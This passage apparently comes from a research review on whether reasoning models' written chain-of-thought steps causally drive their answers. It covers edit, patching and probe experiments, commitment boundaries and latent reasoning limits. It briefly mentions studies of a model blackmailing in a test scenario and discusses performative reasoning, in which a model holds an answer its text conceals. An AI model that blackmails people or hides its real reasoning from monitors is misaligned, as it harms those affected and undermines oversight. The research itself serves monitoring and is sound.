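The same group inserted doubts, ethical considerations and other thoughts that might discourage blackmail into the model's chain of thought. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences that the model had produced in the same context had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can understate how much the reasoning matters. The content could also explain part of the difference, since a sentence written for the situation may make a more specific point than a general one.

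### Patching activations

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two versions of a text and copy activations from one run into the other at chosen token positions and a chosen layer. For example, if the problem is 6 × 17 + 9, they might leave "6 × 17 = 102" in the text but replace the activations at "102" with those from a run in which the text had 104 instead. If the model then answers 113, information at that position and layer can affect the answer. If it still answers 111, it may have taken the original number from an earlier layer or another position. A positive result can also mislead, because an artificial combination of activations may affect the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

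### From an unchanged answer to an unused step

Many claims that a step is decorative rest on this argument:

1. The researchers corrupted the step.
2. The model still gave its original answer.
3. If the model had been using the step, corrupting it would have changed the answer.

Therefore, the model was not using the step.

This test works only if the corrupted step implies a different answer, and sometimes it doesn't. In one of Jia and Mu's examples, a model has to evaluate "not(True) and False", and the altered step says that not(True) is True. The expression is false either way, because anything combined with False by "and" is false. So the model would have given the same answer even if it had followed the error.

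The second premise is easier to check, but an edit can affect the reasoning without changing the answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine models, on problems that all of them had originally solved. A model counted as having recovered if at least five of eight continuations were correct, and most models nearly always recovered. But replacing a step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph more than doubled the length of one 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning, even though the model usually still reached the right answer.

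The third premise causes the most trouble. It fails if another step contains the same information, as in the cases of redundancy described earlier. It also fails if the model corrects the error. A model that normally reads 102 from its first step might find 104 there, recalculate 6 × 17 and continue with the right number. Or the edit might make the model switch to another method, such as answering directly from the question. In either case, the model could have relied on the step in its original run and used an alternative only because of the edit.

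Models react when their reasoning is edited. Von Recum and colleagues found that about 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose sharply just after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose a little even when the inserted step was correct but came from another model. In one case the model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and went on. Expressing doubt also seems to help models recover. When the researchers inserted the start of an unrelated chain of thought early in a logic problem, adding "Wait" after it raised the recovery rate by about 20 percentage points.

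Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning had the opposite effect. Doubt fell to about half its usual level, several models' chains became roughly 60% shorter, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other edit. An edit can therefore change the result through its style as well as its content, so a drop in accuracy after a rewording doesn't show that the model needed the original words as steps in a calculation.

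Reasoning models, however, detected edits to their chains of thought with only very modest accuracy and struggled to say what had changed, according to *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026). They were about as good at detecting changes to other models' reasoning as to their own. A model's activations or next few sentences may therefore change in response to an edit that the model can't identify when asked.

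Hiding the question after planting the error, as in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is one way to tell whether the model repaired the error or ignored the chain. The model then has only the corrupted chain to work from, so if it still gets the right answer, it can't have ignored the chain and answered from the question. This method works less well if the model restated the question at the start of its reasoning, as many do.

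### An edit that changes how the model adds

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether an edit can change how a model reaches its answer. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add two three-digit numbers. The model might be able to do such sums without writing anything down, so it was unclear whether it used its written steps. In those steps, it usually adds the hundreds, tens and units in turn. The researchers wrote 256 chains in this format that differed only in their numbers. For 123 + 456, the steps would be 123 + 400 = 523, 523 + 50 = 573 and 573 + 6 = 579, followed by the sum.

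They then changed a single number, for example turning "523 + 50" into "623 + 50", and checked whether the model next wrote 673 or 573. Averaged over five steps, it wrote the number that followed from the change 39.3% of the time. In one step it only had to copy the finished sum from the line before, yet it copied the altered number only about half the time. By the usual argument, these results mean that the model often didn't use its steps.

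In a second experiment, the researchers let the model continue freely after the error. Two people labelled 60 continuations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| Type of continuation | What the model does | Human labels | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error to a wrong sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
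| Recovery | Adds an unnecessary step that leads back to the right sum, without first mentioning the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | Carries the error through the working but then states the right sum | 13.3% | 6.0% |

People labelled continuations for only five sums, each tested with the error in twelve different positions. Claude agreed with them on 57 of these 60 continuations, though the researchers had adjusted its instructions until it did. The differences between the columns therefore probably come more from the small sample than from the judge.

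Kang and colleagues treat correction and follow-through as signs of reasoning, and recovery and override as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. In one recovery, an edit changed the 100 in 252 + 175 to 500, and the model subtracted 325 to get back to the right total. The choice of 325 is hard to explain unless the model already had some idea of the answer. Corrections are more ambiguous, because the model might be comparing the altered line with the sum in front of it or with a final answer it has already worked out.

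They also criticise Lanham and colleagues' measure of how often a model keeps its original answer after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning. The measure treats correcting the mistake and following it as opposite results, although in both cases the model has read the altered step and responded to it.

The next experiments examined what happened inside the model at the second addition, "523 + 50" in the example. The researchers patched the number's activations instead of changing the text. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model use the altered number, while patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the result unchanged. Kang's group suggest that the early layers check whether a number fits the rest of the text, so a change takes effect if it comes after that check but before the model has determined its output.

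If so, the model should also attend to different parts of the text after it detects a problem. To test this, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the ones before it, on 20 other sums, with one set from unedited chains and another from edited ones. They then forced each set onto the model while it read the 256 edited chains. The model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time when they left its attention alone, 73.3% with attention from unedited chains, and 14.7% with attention from edited chains. The low figure for edited chains shows that forcing a pattern onto the model doesn't by itself make it follow the altered number.

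A simpler test reported in an appendix may be just as informative. The running total appears twice in the working, as the result of one addition and at the start of the next, so changing only one copy creates a visible mismatch.

| What the researchers did at the second addition | How often the model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Changed the first copy of the running total | 9.4% |
| Changed the second copy | 21.1% |
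| Changed the second copy and forced attention from unedited chains | 73.3% |
| Changed both copies | 100% |

With both copies altered, the example would read 123 + 400 = 623, then 623 + 50. The model continued from the wrong total every time, even though 123 + 400 is 523. This is strong evidence that it uses the running total when the two copies agree. When they disagreed, the model usually seemed to recover the right number from the original question. This suggests it could manage without the written total, but not that it normally did.

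The same thing happened at the end of the chain, which states the sum twice. Changing only the last statement never altered the answer the model gave the user, while changing both altered it 99.2% of the time. Anyone who changed only the last one would have concluded that the model ignored its reasoning.

The results for other steps are less consistent. Attention patterns from unedited chains generally made the model follow the altered number more often, but at the first statement of the finished sum, patterns from both edited and unedited chains made it do so less often. At the first addition, patterns from edited chains made the model produce almost random numbers. Forcing attention patterns onto a model evidently disrupts it somewhat, apart from the effect being tested. The original and altered numbers also often both had a substantial probability at the same step, so the model's reliance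 on its text was a matter of degree.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a different prompt and found a similar effect of layer at one step. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed altered numbers much more often than GPT-OSS-20B did. These results all concern short sums. Harder problems may give a model fewer ways to bypass an altered step, but a single step in a hard problem can be as easy as these additions.

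### An edit that makes a step look more important

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, reached the opposite conclusion about editing text. They gave two small Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented words, so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. To find the keeper of Blorin's rival, for example, a model would have to look up the rival, write down its name, and then look up its keeper. The problems took two to six lookups.

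For each step, the researchers altered one fact so that the lookup gave a different name. They made sure the list also contained the facts needed to continue from that name, so they knew which final answer should follow. They then copied the activations for the different name into the original run, at the point where the model had written the original name. They counted a patch as successful only if the model gave the predicted answer. This is stricter than checking whether the answer changed, because a patch that only disrupts the model is unlikely to produce the right invented word.

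With patches at layer 8, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. It did so 11.3% of the time with patches at random positions, and never with patches made after the answer. When the researchers instead edited the name in the text and let the model continue, it gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 cases only the patch did. The gap between the two methods was about 20 percentage points for problems with two lookups and 7 points for problems with six.

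Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text of a model's steps overstates how much the model relies on them. A model might normally work out the answer in its activations, but start again from the written name if that name is changed. The edit would then create the dependence that the test was meant to measure.

That is possible, but the patches may also have been incomplete. A text edit replaces the name at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later positions can still read it. Some patches also covered only part of a name, because the two names had different lengths. To check the most a patch could achieve, the researchers patched the relevant fact in the prompt. This gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so it is not surprising that patching scored below the 88.2% for text editing. The 76.9% is therefore better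 read as a cautious estimate of the share of steps that the model uses.

The two studies reach opposite results partly because their tasks differ. In Kang's sums, an altered number conflicts with another copy of the same number, and the model can work out the right one. The model therefore resists the edit, which makes it seem to rely on the step less than it normally does. In the lookup problems, an altered name is still a valid entry in the list, so the model can continue from it without meeting a contradiction. It would have to repeat the earlier lookup to discover the error.

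The alternatives to text editing also bias results in different directions. Kang's group made an effect more likely by forcing the model to read the altered number as it would an ordinary one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane left traces of the original name in place, which makes an effect less likely. Text editing has no fixed bias, so no single correction can make its results measure normal use.

### Finding decorative reasoning and causing it

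Ali Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose activations outsiders can't see. Saffarini used 30 problems per model and corrupted each chain in four ways, by changing a calculation, reversing a piece of logic, swapping a fact or deleting a step. That made 1,320 trials. The models had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch.

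Saffarini counts reasoning as decorative if corrupting it doesn't change the model's answer, even though the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. The repetition requirement rules out cases where the model failed to understand the altered text. About a fifth of trials showed decorative reasoning. Across all trials, 56.1% passed the test of faithfulness, with 67% to 69% for the newest large models and 35% to 42% for the smallest.

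The four corruptions can't have made the reasoning decorative, because the models had already written their chains when Saffarini corrupted them. Calling the corruptions a "reproducible trigger" for decorative reasoning, as the paper does, could therefore give the wrong impression, though they may reveal that a model didn't need a step. To find out what causes decorative reasoning, one would have to change something before the model starts to write, such as the problem, the prompt or the training. The request for an answer from scratch may also encourage a model to set the written reasoning aside, in which case the test would show answers to be more independent of that reasoning than they are in ordinary use.

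Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted chain contained an error. They found it only 4.1% of the time with a hint and 1.5% without one. These rates are hard to reconcile with a result from Von Recum and colleagues, who report that OpenAI's o3 correctly located the first mistake in 91% of arithmetic chains on an existing benchmark. The layout of the chains may explain some of the difference. When Saffarini used chains with a fixed "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, apparent detection rose above 95%, because the models only had to spot an altered piece of text. Still, a rate near zero for models as strong as GPT-5 may reflect the trial's setup or scoring more than the models' ability to detect errors.

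### Bypass or self-correction

When a model reaches its original answer after an error, researchers often try to tell from the text of its continuation whether it corrected the mistake or bypassed it. Jia and Mu had a language model judge the same 15,336 continuations under four sets of instructions, changing only the wording of the instructions. The share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

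The judge's instructions can change how a response is classified. For the expression "not(True) and False", a step was altered to give not(True) as True, but the model used the correct value, False, in its next line. Under its main instructions, the judge classified this as self-correction because the model had restored the correct value. Under stricter instructions, it classified the same response as bypass because the model never mentioned the error. Both labels fit the text, but self-correction implies that the model read the altered claim and rejected it, while bypass implies that the claim made no difference.

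Jia and Mu then had two people label 500 continuations using an agreed definition, and the two gave the same label to 97.4% of them. Nearly all their disagreements were between bypass and self-correction. When the people disagreed with the main judge, it had usually labeled the continuation self-correction and they had labeled it bypass. A clear definition can therefore make the labels consistent, but it can't show what happened in the model's activations. Kang's experiments suggest that a model can detect an altered number and work around it without writing about it, and human readers would label that as bypass too.

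Judgments about whether the model followed the error to a wrong answer are more reliable. The two people agreed in every case, and their verdicts matched the paper's labels 96.2% of the time. The share of propagated errors also stayed constant under all four sets of instructions, but that adds no further support because the judge saw only continuations that the researchers had already classified as not following the error. A low rate of error propagation shows that a model tends to withstand planted errors, but calling its reasoning decorative also requires evidence that the model didn't repair them.

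### What agreement between tests would establish

Agreement between two tests is most informative when the tests would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a chain of thought contains "6 × 17 = 102" followed by "102 + 9 = 111". One test deletes the first step, and another changes its result to 104. If both tests keep the later step, the model can still read 102 there, which could explain why neither edit changes the answer. Letting the model write its own continuation after each edit would remove the original later step, but the model could still redo the multiplication.

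A step very likely helped to produce the answer if a text edit and an activation patch both lead to the same predicted answer, and resampling the step from the model's own alternatives also changes the outcome. The text edit shows that the model can follow the written content, the patch shows where that content has its effect, and resampling shows that the step matters even without inserting text the model didn't write. If resampling alone shows no effect, the step could still be one that the model always writes and always needs.

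A null finding needs more evidence. Researchers would have to alter every copy of the information consistently, check that the altered version implies a different answer, and look in both the text and the activations for signs that the model repaired the change. If the answer still didn't change, and resampling until the content was completely absent made no difference either, they could reasonably conclude that the model didn't use what the step said on that problem. The step's tokens could still help by giving the model more room to compute, as rows of dots can.

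Existing tests agree only loosely. Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with a method that blocks all attention to a sentence and measures the effect on each later sentence. The two were positively correlated in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement comes from random variation, and some arises because blocking attention measures direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones. The correlation suggests that both methods detect something real, but it is too weak for one to replace the other when deciding whether a particular step is decorative.

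## Steps written after the answer has settled

Reasoning models often keep writing after they could already have given their answer. The later steps can't help them find it, so they are an obvious place to look for decorative steps, though a late step can still change a settled answer.

A model can reach its answer early in three ways. In the pencil problem, it might have 111 in its activations before it writes anything. It might compute 111 while writing step 1 and continue without revealing it, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. Or it might state 111 in step 2 and then write the check. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) applies the philosophical term "epiphenomenal", which means having causes but no effects, to everything a model writes after its answer has settled. These descriptions overlap, since a model that has its answer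 from the start may also fail to reveal it.

### Finding an answer that the text doesn't reveal

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model in the addition experiments. Both answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's eventual choice in three ways:

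- An attention probe pooled the activations at all the tokens so far and gave a probability for each option. The researchers had trained it on chains cut at random points, so it could make a prediction at any stage.
- For a forced answer, they read off the probabilities that the model gave to the four letters.
- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

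If the probe and the forced answer predict the final choice well before the second model can, the first model has an answer that its text doesn't reveal. Boppana's group call this gap performativity and measure it by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rises over the course of the reasoning. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 90% while the second model's rises from 20% to 90%, the rates differ by 0.6. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on general knowledge and close to zero on the science questions.

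A figure of zero doesn't rule out a hidden answer, because the probe could be ahead by the same amount throughout. The second model's instructions also encouraged it to abstain when unsure, which probably widened the gap early on.

In one example, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish in 215 of R1's 522 general knowledge chains and 124 of GPT-OSS-120B's 514. These chains are good evidence that an answer can be available before the first step. They can't show how often a model abandons an answer it starts out confident of, because they exclude any chain in which confidence later fell below 90%.

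Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, used only forced answers. After each line of reasoning, they made the model answer 128 times and measured the share of answers that were right. On many questions this share stopped changing long before the model stopped writing, sometimes within the first 10% to 20% of the tokens it was allowed.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) provides weaker evidence. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem. Given one solution that turned out right and one that turned out wrong, it ranked them correctly 84% of the time. But the probe predicted success rather than the answer, and a model can be likely to solve a problem before it has solved it. Some of the signal also came from the difficulty of the problem, since the figure fell to 77% among easy problems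 and 72% among hard ones.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues tried to find the sentence at which an answer settles. They forced an answer after every sentence of each chain. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's confidence after *i* sentences, which they measure by the probability of the answer's first token, and let *p*₀ be its confidence with no reasoning at all. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest rise:

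*i*\* = the value of *i* that maximises *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

In the pencil problem, suppose confidence is 0.20 with no reasoning, 0.30 after step 1, 0.97 after step 2 and 0.98 after the check. Confidence rises by 0.10, 0.67 and 0.01, so the boundary is at step 2 and the check comes after it.

Every chain has a largest rise in confidence, so this formula will find a boundary even if confidence grows gradually. The abruptness of the rise is more informative. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full chain.

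The study covered GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The boundary came earliest in Gemma's chains, after 13% to 23% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, compared with 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B's. Scalena's group conclude that the model family affects the position more than the task does. However, the percentage also depends on how much a model writes after the boundary. If two models both need 20 sentences to find an answer, and one then writes 20 more while the other writes 80, their boundaries fall at 50% and 20%. An early boundary may therefore mean that a model found the answer quickly or that it kept writing for a long time afterwards.

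The researchers excluded chains if the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or if reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removed most answers that were fixed before the first step, so the percentages cover only problems where the model needed at least some of its reasoning. They also discarded chains in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as can happen with 420 and 49. That affected about 9% of chains overall but 51 of Gemma's 90 chains on AIME, leaving only 39 for that result.

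Before the boundary, models often seemed to consider other answers. Scalena's group counted a mid-guess whenever the forced answer differed from the final one and the model's confidence was above the halfway point. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B's chains with mid-guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went directly to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same mid-guesses, which would be unlikely if they were random. But some may have been intermediate results. One of Gemma's solutions ended with 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, and a model forced to answer after working out 21 might well give that.

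### Errors before and after the boundary

A stable forced answer shows that a model doesn't need the rest of its chain to reach that answer. To test whether the later text could still affect that answer, Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers on each side of the boundary in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME chains. They chose a share of the numbers at random, raised or lowered each by up to 5, and made the model answer.

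| Share of numbers changed | Original answer kept, errors before the boundary | Original answer kept, errors after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions differ in more than where the errors are. When the researchers corrupted the text before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, so the model had only the damaged text to work from. When they corrupted the text after the boundary, they kept the intact steps that had led to the answer. A fairer comparison would also damage the early text while keeping the later text. If the later text then led the model back to its original answer, it would be redundant when the early steps are intact, but still able to affect the answer.

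Scalena's group conclude that the later steps have little or no impact on the answer, but the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that the original later steps weren't needed. The 72% figure is hard to reconcile with the broader conclusion, because changing half the numbers after the boundary changed more than a quarter of the answers, even though the model could still read the correct earlier steps. Some of these changes may have come from altered restatements of the answer, which Garcia found small models often copy. Even so, the model was evidently using some of what it had written after its answer settled. Scalena's group also caution that the later steps could have uses that a forced answer doesn't measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping it with follow-up questions.

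### Self-checks and "aha" moments

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and reconsider what they just wrote. According to *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture-and-word puzzles, researchers increasingly discuss these as "aha" moments, although recent studies suggest they don't necessarily improve performance.

Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark turning points (backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations) and compared chains in which the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout with the rest. On general knowledge questions, R1 wrote 2.0 turning points per 100 steps in the confident chains and 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. The researchers take this as evidence that turning points reflect real uncertainty.

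Combined with the overall rates in the paper, these rates imply that about 15% of R1's turning points and 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's came in chains where the probe was confident from start to finish. That is too many to support the abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts.

The same researchers also checked whether individual turning points coincided with shifts in the probe's confidence. They counted a shift when the probability of the leading option changed by 20% between two steps, then looked for turning points within the next ten steps. In GPT-OSS-120B's general knowledge chains, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. On the science questions the pattern reversed, and the results depended substantially on the window size. So if a chain has many turning points, the model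 was probably unsure about the question, but a particular "Wait" is weak evidence that it was changing its mind at that moment.

Zhao and colleagues studied individual steps and found some self-checks with almost no causal weight. In one example, a model works out the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes that it should compute this more accurately, does so and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check had a causal score below 0.005. Most self-checks in the original work on smaller models scored higher, so this example doesn't show that self-checks in general are decorative.

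Scalena and colleagues counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. These sentences were about equally common before and after the commitment boundary, so you can't tell from this wording whether the answer has already settled.

These findings are compatible. Boppana's group compared whole chains, and a chain from a difficult question can contain many expressions of doubt, some of which come after the model has resolved the difficulty. Scalena's group excluded questions their models could answer correctly without reasoning, so their chains probably resemble the less confident ones in Boppana's study, where doubt is more common. The two groups also counted slightly different things. Gemini was told to mark only genuine changes of course, so it may have left out routine checks like the one on the octagon.

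The conflict is over how to interpret turning points. Boppana's group say the turning points are genuine when they appear, but comparing whole chains can't establish that for single steps, and the group's own test of single steps gave mixed results.

### Why early errors do more damage when late steps score higher

Results on step position also seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps have higher True-Thinking Scores on average. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, early errors did more damage. When Jia and Mu planted an error a quarter of the way through a chain, Gemma-2-9B went on to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for errors halfway through and 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through.

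The two groups measure the answer at different points. Zhao's group make the model answer immediately after the step. In the pencil problem, the model might give 111 a probability of only 0.15 after a correct step 1, and 0.05 after one with 104 in place of 102. The difference is small because the model hasn't yet added the loose pencils. After step 2, changing the total from 111 to 113 might lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.20. Jia and Mu let the model continue, so the 104 in step 1 can affect step 2 and everything after it.

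An early error also has more steps in which to spread. In Jia and Mu's experiment, errors led to a wrong answer 19.7% of the time when one or two steps remained, and 41.0% when nine or more remained. The number of remaining steps doesn't fully explain the effect of position. With three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle errors and 30.6% for late errors. The mix of tasks matters too. Those late errors led to a wrong answer 38.1% of the time on the hardest set of tasks, but only 4.8% of the time on school word problems.

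*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment that introduced faults into a Phi model's computation or memory instead of editing its text. The faults occurred at points between the 2nd and 64th generated tokens, and the model was less likely to recover from the earlier ones. In one school mathematics problem, faults at most points left accuracy near 100%, but faults at two points lowered it by up to 10%. Those points probably correspond to tokens that later reasoning depends on, such as numbers in a calculation, so a token's role in the reasoning can matter more than how early it comes.

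The high scores of late steps are consistent with the idea that reasoning no longer affects the answer after the boundary, because a late step often repeats the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' test, this repetition can raise the step's score by helping the model when the earlier steps are corrupt. In Scalena's test of later errors, the earlier steps are intact, so the repetition adds little.

Researchers can separate the effect of reading the answer early from other differences between studies by planting the same error and varying only what happens next. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* uses one variant that ends the reasoning immediately after the error and another that adds the word "Wait" to encourage the model to go back over it.

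### Checks that seldom find an error

A late check might be worth writing even if it usually changes nothing. Suppose a model's first answer is wrong on 5 of 100 problems, and its checks lead it to correct 3 of those. On the other 97 problems the check has no effect on the answer, so someone studying individual chains could reasonably call nearly all the checks decorative. But without the checks, the model would get 5 problems wrong instead of 2.

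Checks can also do harm. *FoE* (2026) argues that once a mistake enters a chain, a model tends to reuse it and build further mistakes on it. In the paper's experiments, models that went on to write alternative solutions made more errors in them than in their first solution. If *e* is the share of first answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those that checking corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

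Gain in accuracy = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example, *e* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.6. If checking also changes 1% of right answers to wrong ones, the gain falls from 3 percentage points to about 2. If it changes 4%, checking makes the model slightly less accurate.

The commitment boundary can't be used to tell whether late checks are worthwhile, because researchers locate it in hindsight. If a check overturns an answer, the model's confidence in the new answer rises at or after the check, so the boundary will usually fall there. The checks after the boundary are therefore mostly ones that confirmed the answer. Their lack of effect is partly a result of this selection, and doesn't show that the model would have ignored a check that found a mistake.

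In Scalena and colleagues' data, 41% of GPT-OSS-20B's chains on MATH-500 (1,789 of 4,366) contained at least one point where the model, when forced to answer partway through, confidently gave an answer that it later replaced. This figure overstates how often models change their answers, since some of the early answers were probably intermediate results and the sample left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning. It also doesn't show that self-checks caused the changes. Still, it means that early confidence in a forced answer is not a reliable sign that the rest of the chain is unnecessary.

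Some late steps clearly correct mistakes. One question in Boppana and colleagues' study asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. After R1 had gone through the options, the probe indicated that it was 90% confident in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. Step 38 covered the difference between the versions, and both R1's answer and the probe's prediction changed. The step that uncovered a sign error in Du and colleagues' geometry problem is a similar case.

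Whether a check protects against errors depends on what the model does when the check disagrees with its earlier work. Zhao and colleagues' sufficiency test comes close to measuring this, because it puts a correct check after corrupted steps. When the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer, they shifted its activations at the check in the direction that distinguishes high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. At the most effective layer, this corrected about 51% of these answers. Some of that improvement may not be specific to the direction they used, since random changes to the activations corrected between 21% and 77% of wrong answers in a related test.

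If a model ignores a check even when it contradicts the earlier steps, the check doesn't protect the answer from errors, however sensible it looks. But the test may exaggerate how often this happens, because the model has to answer immediately after the check. If it could continue, it might notice the contradiction and work out which result was right. A better test would plant an error before a late check, let the model write its own check and continue to an answer, and compare how often it answered correctly with how often a model did when stopped before the check.

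## Problem difficulty relative to the model

A model that already has its answer doesn't need the steps that follow, and it is more likely to have its answer early when the problem is easy for it. Many researchers therefore expect decorative steps mainly on easy problems. In outline, the argument is:

1. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, it doesn't need its written steps.
2. If it can't, then apart from lucky guesses it can reach the right answer only by using them.
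3. The harder a problem is for a model, the less likely the model is to solve it without writing.

Therefore, steps are more often decorative on problems that are easy for the model.

The conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true, because a model can use written steps on a problem it could solve without them, and it can also write unused sentences on a problem it needs to reason through. Theory supports the claim that some problems need written steps, but only experiments can show whether difficulty predicts which steps do no causal work.

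### Why some problems need written steps

The fixed number of layers in a forward pass matters most for problems that need many operations in sequence, each depending on the one before. Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order A, B, C, D, E. A model receives a list of swaps, starting with the first and third books and then the second and fifth, and has to give the final order. If it writes down the order after each swap (C, B, A, D, E and then C, E, A, D, B), each line takes only one swap to work out from the line before, so the model can follow a very long list.

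Without writing out steps, the model could save layers by combining the swaps in pairs in parallel, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps would take 3 rounds and 1,024 would take 10. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model's number of layers is fixed.

Complexity theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. These are the problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits whose units each count their active inputs and compare the count with a threshold. Keeping track of the books is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, which allows the depth to grow slowly with the length of the input. If NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ doesn't, which is a standard conjecture, no such transformer can track the books through a list of unlimited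 length without writing out intermediate steps.

The result concerns lists of any length, so it doesn't rule out that a model with dozens of layers could track ten swaps. It also doesn't apply to every problem that people solve in steps. Adding a long list of numbers and multiplying two large numbers are both in TC⁰, so in principle a fixed number of layers is enough, though a model may not have learned to do it that way. The number of lines in a worked solution therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many lines a model needs to write.

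Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds apply the same idea to particular models, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into a measure that AI companies could report for their own systems. Both give only upper limits, so researchers still have to test what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

### What models solve without writing

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a simple task in which models retrieve an item at each step and combine it with the result so far. When they had to answer directly, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed once a single response required more than six steps. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 40 times as many as the smallest model tested, so size alone didn't remove the limit. All the models could do considerably more steps when they wrote out their reasoning.

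Difficulty can depend on how familiar the model is with the material, as well as on the number of steps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), the researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Without written steps, the models failed when both facts were invented but sometimes succeeded when they already knew one of them. A model may therefore need written steps for unfamiliar material but not for a familiar problem with the same structure.

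More recent models can sometimes combine two or three familiar facts. A typical question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of such two-fact questions right and 34% of three-fact questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5.

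Yet *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning, and 51% when filler such as a row of numbers came before its answer. By the argument above, it could have skipped its written steps on about half of these problems. So without written reasoning, a newer model can do worse than its predecessor on one kind of problem and still solve many problems of another kind. We can infer little from a benchmark's name about which of its problems a given model needs to write out.

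### How often models follow a planted error

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* is the largest test of the difficulty hypothesis. Jia and Mu took 7,691 solutions in which Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer in at least three steps. They inserted errors into these solutions and let the model continue, then did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU (a general knowledge test) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, logic problems and other puzzles).

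| Problems | Gemma's accuracy | Gemma followed the error | Llama's accuracy | Llama followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% |
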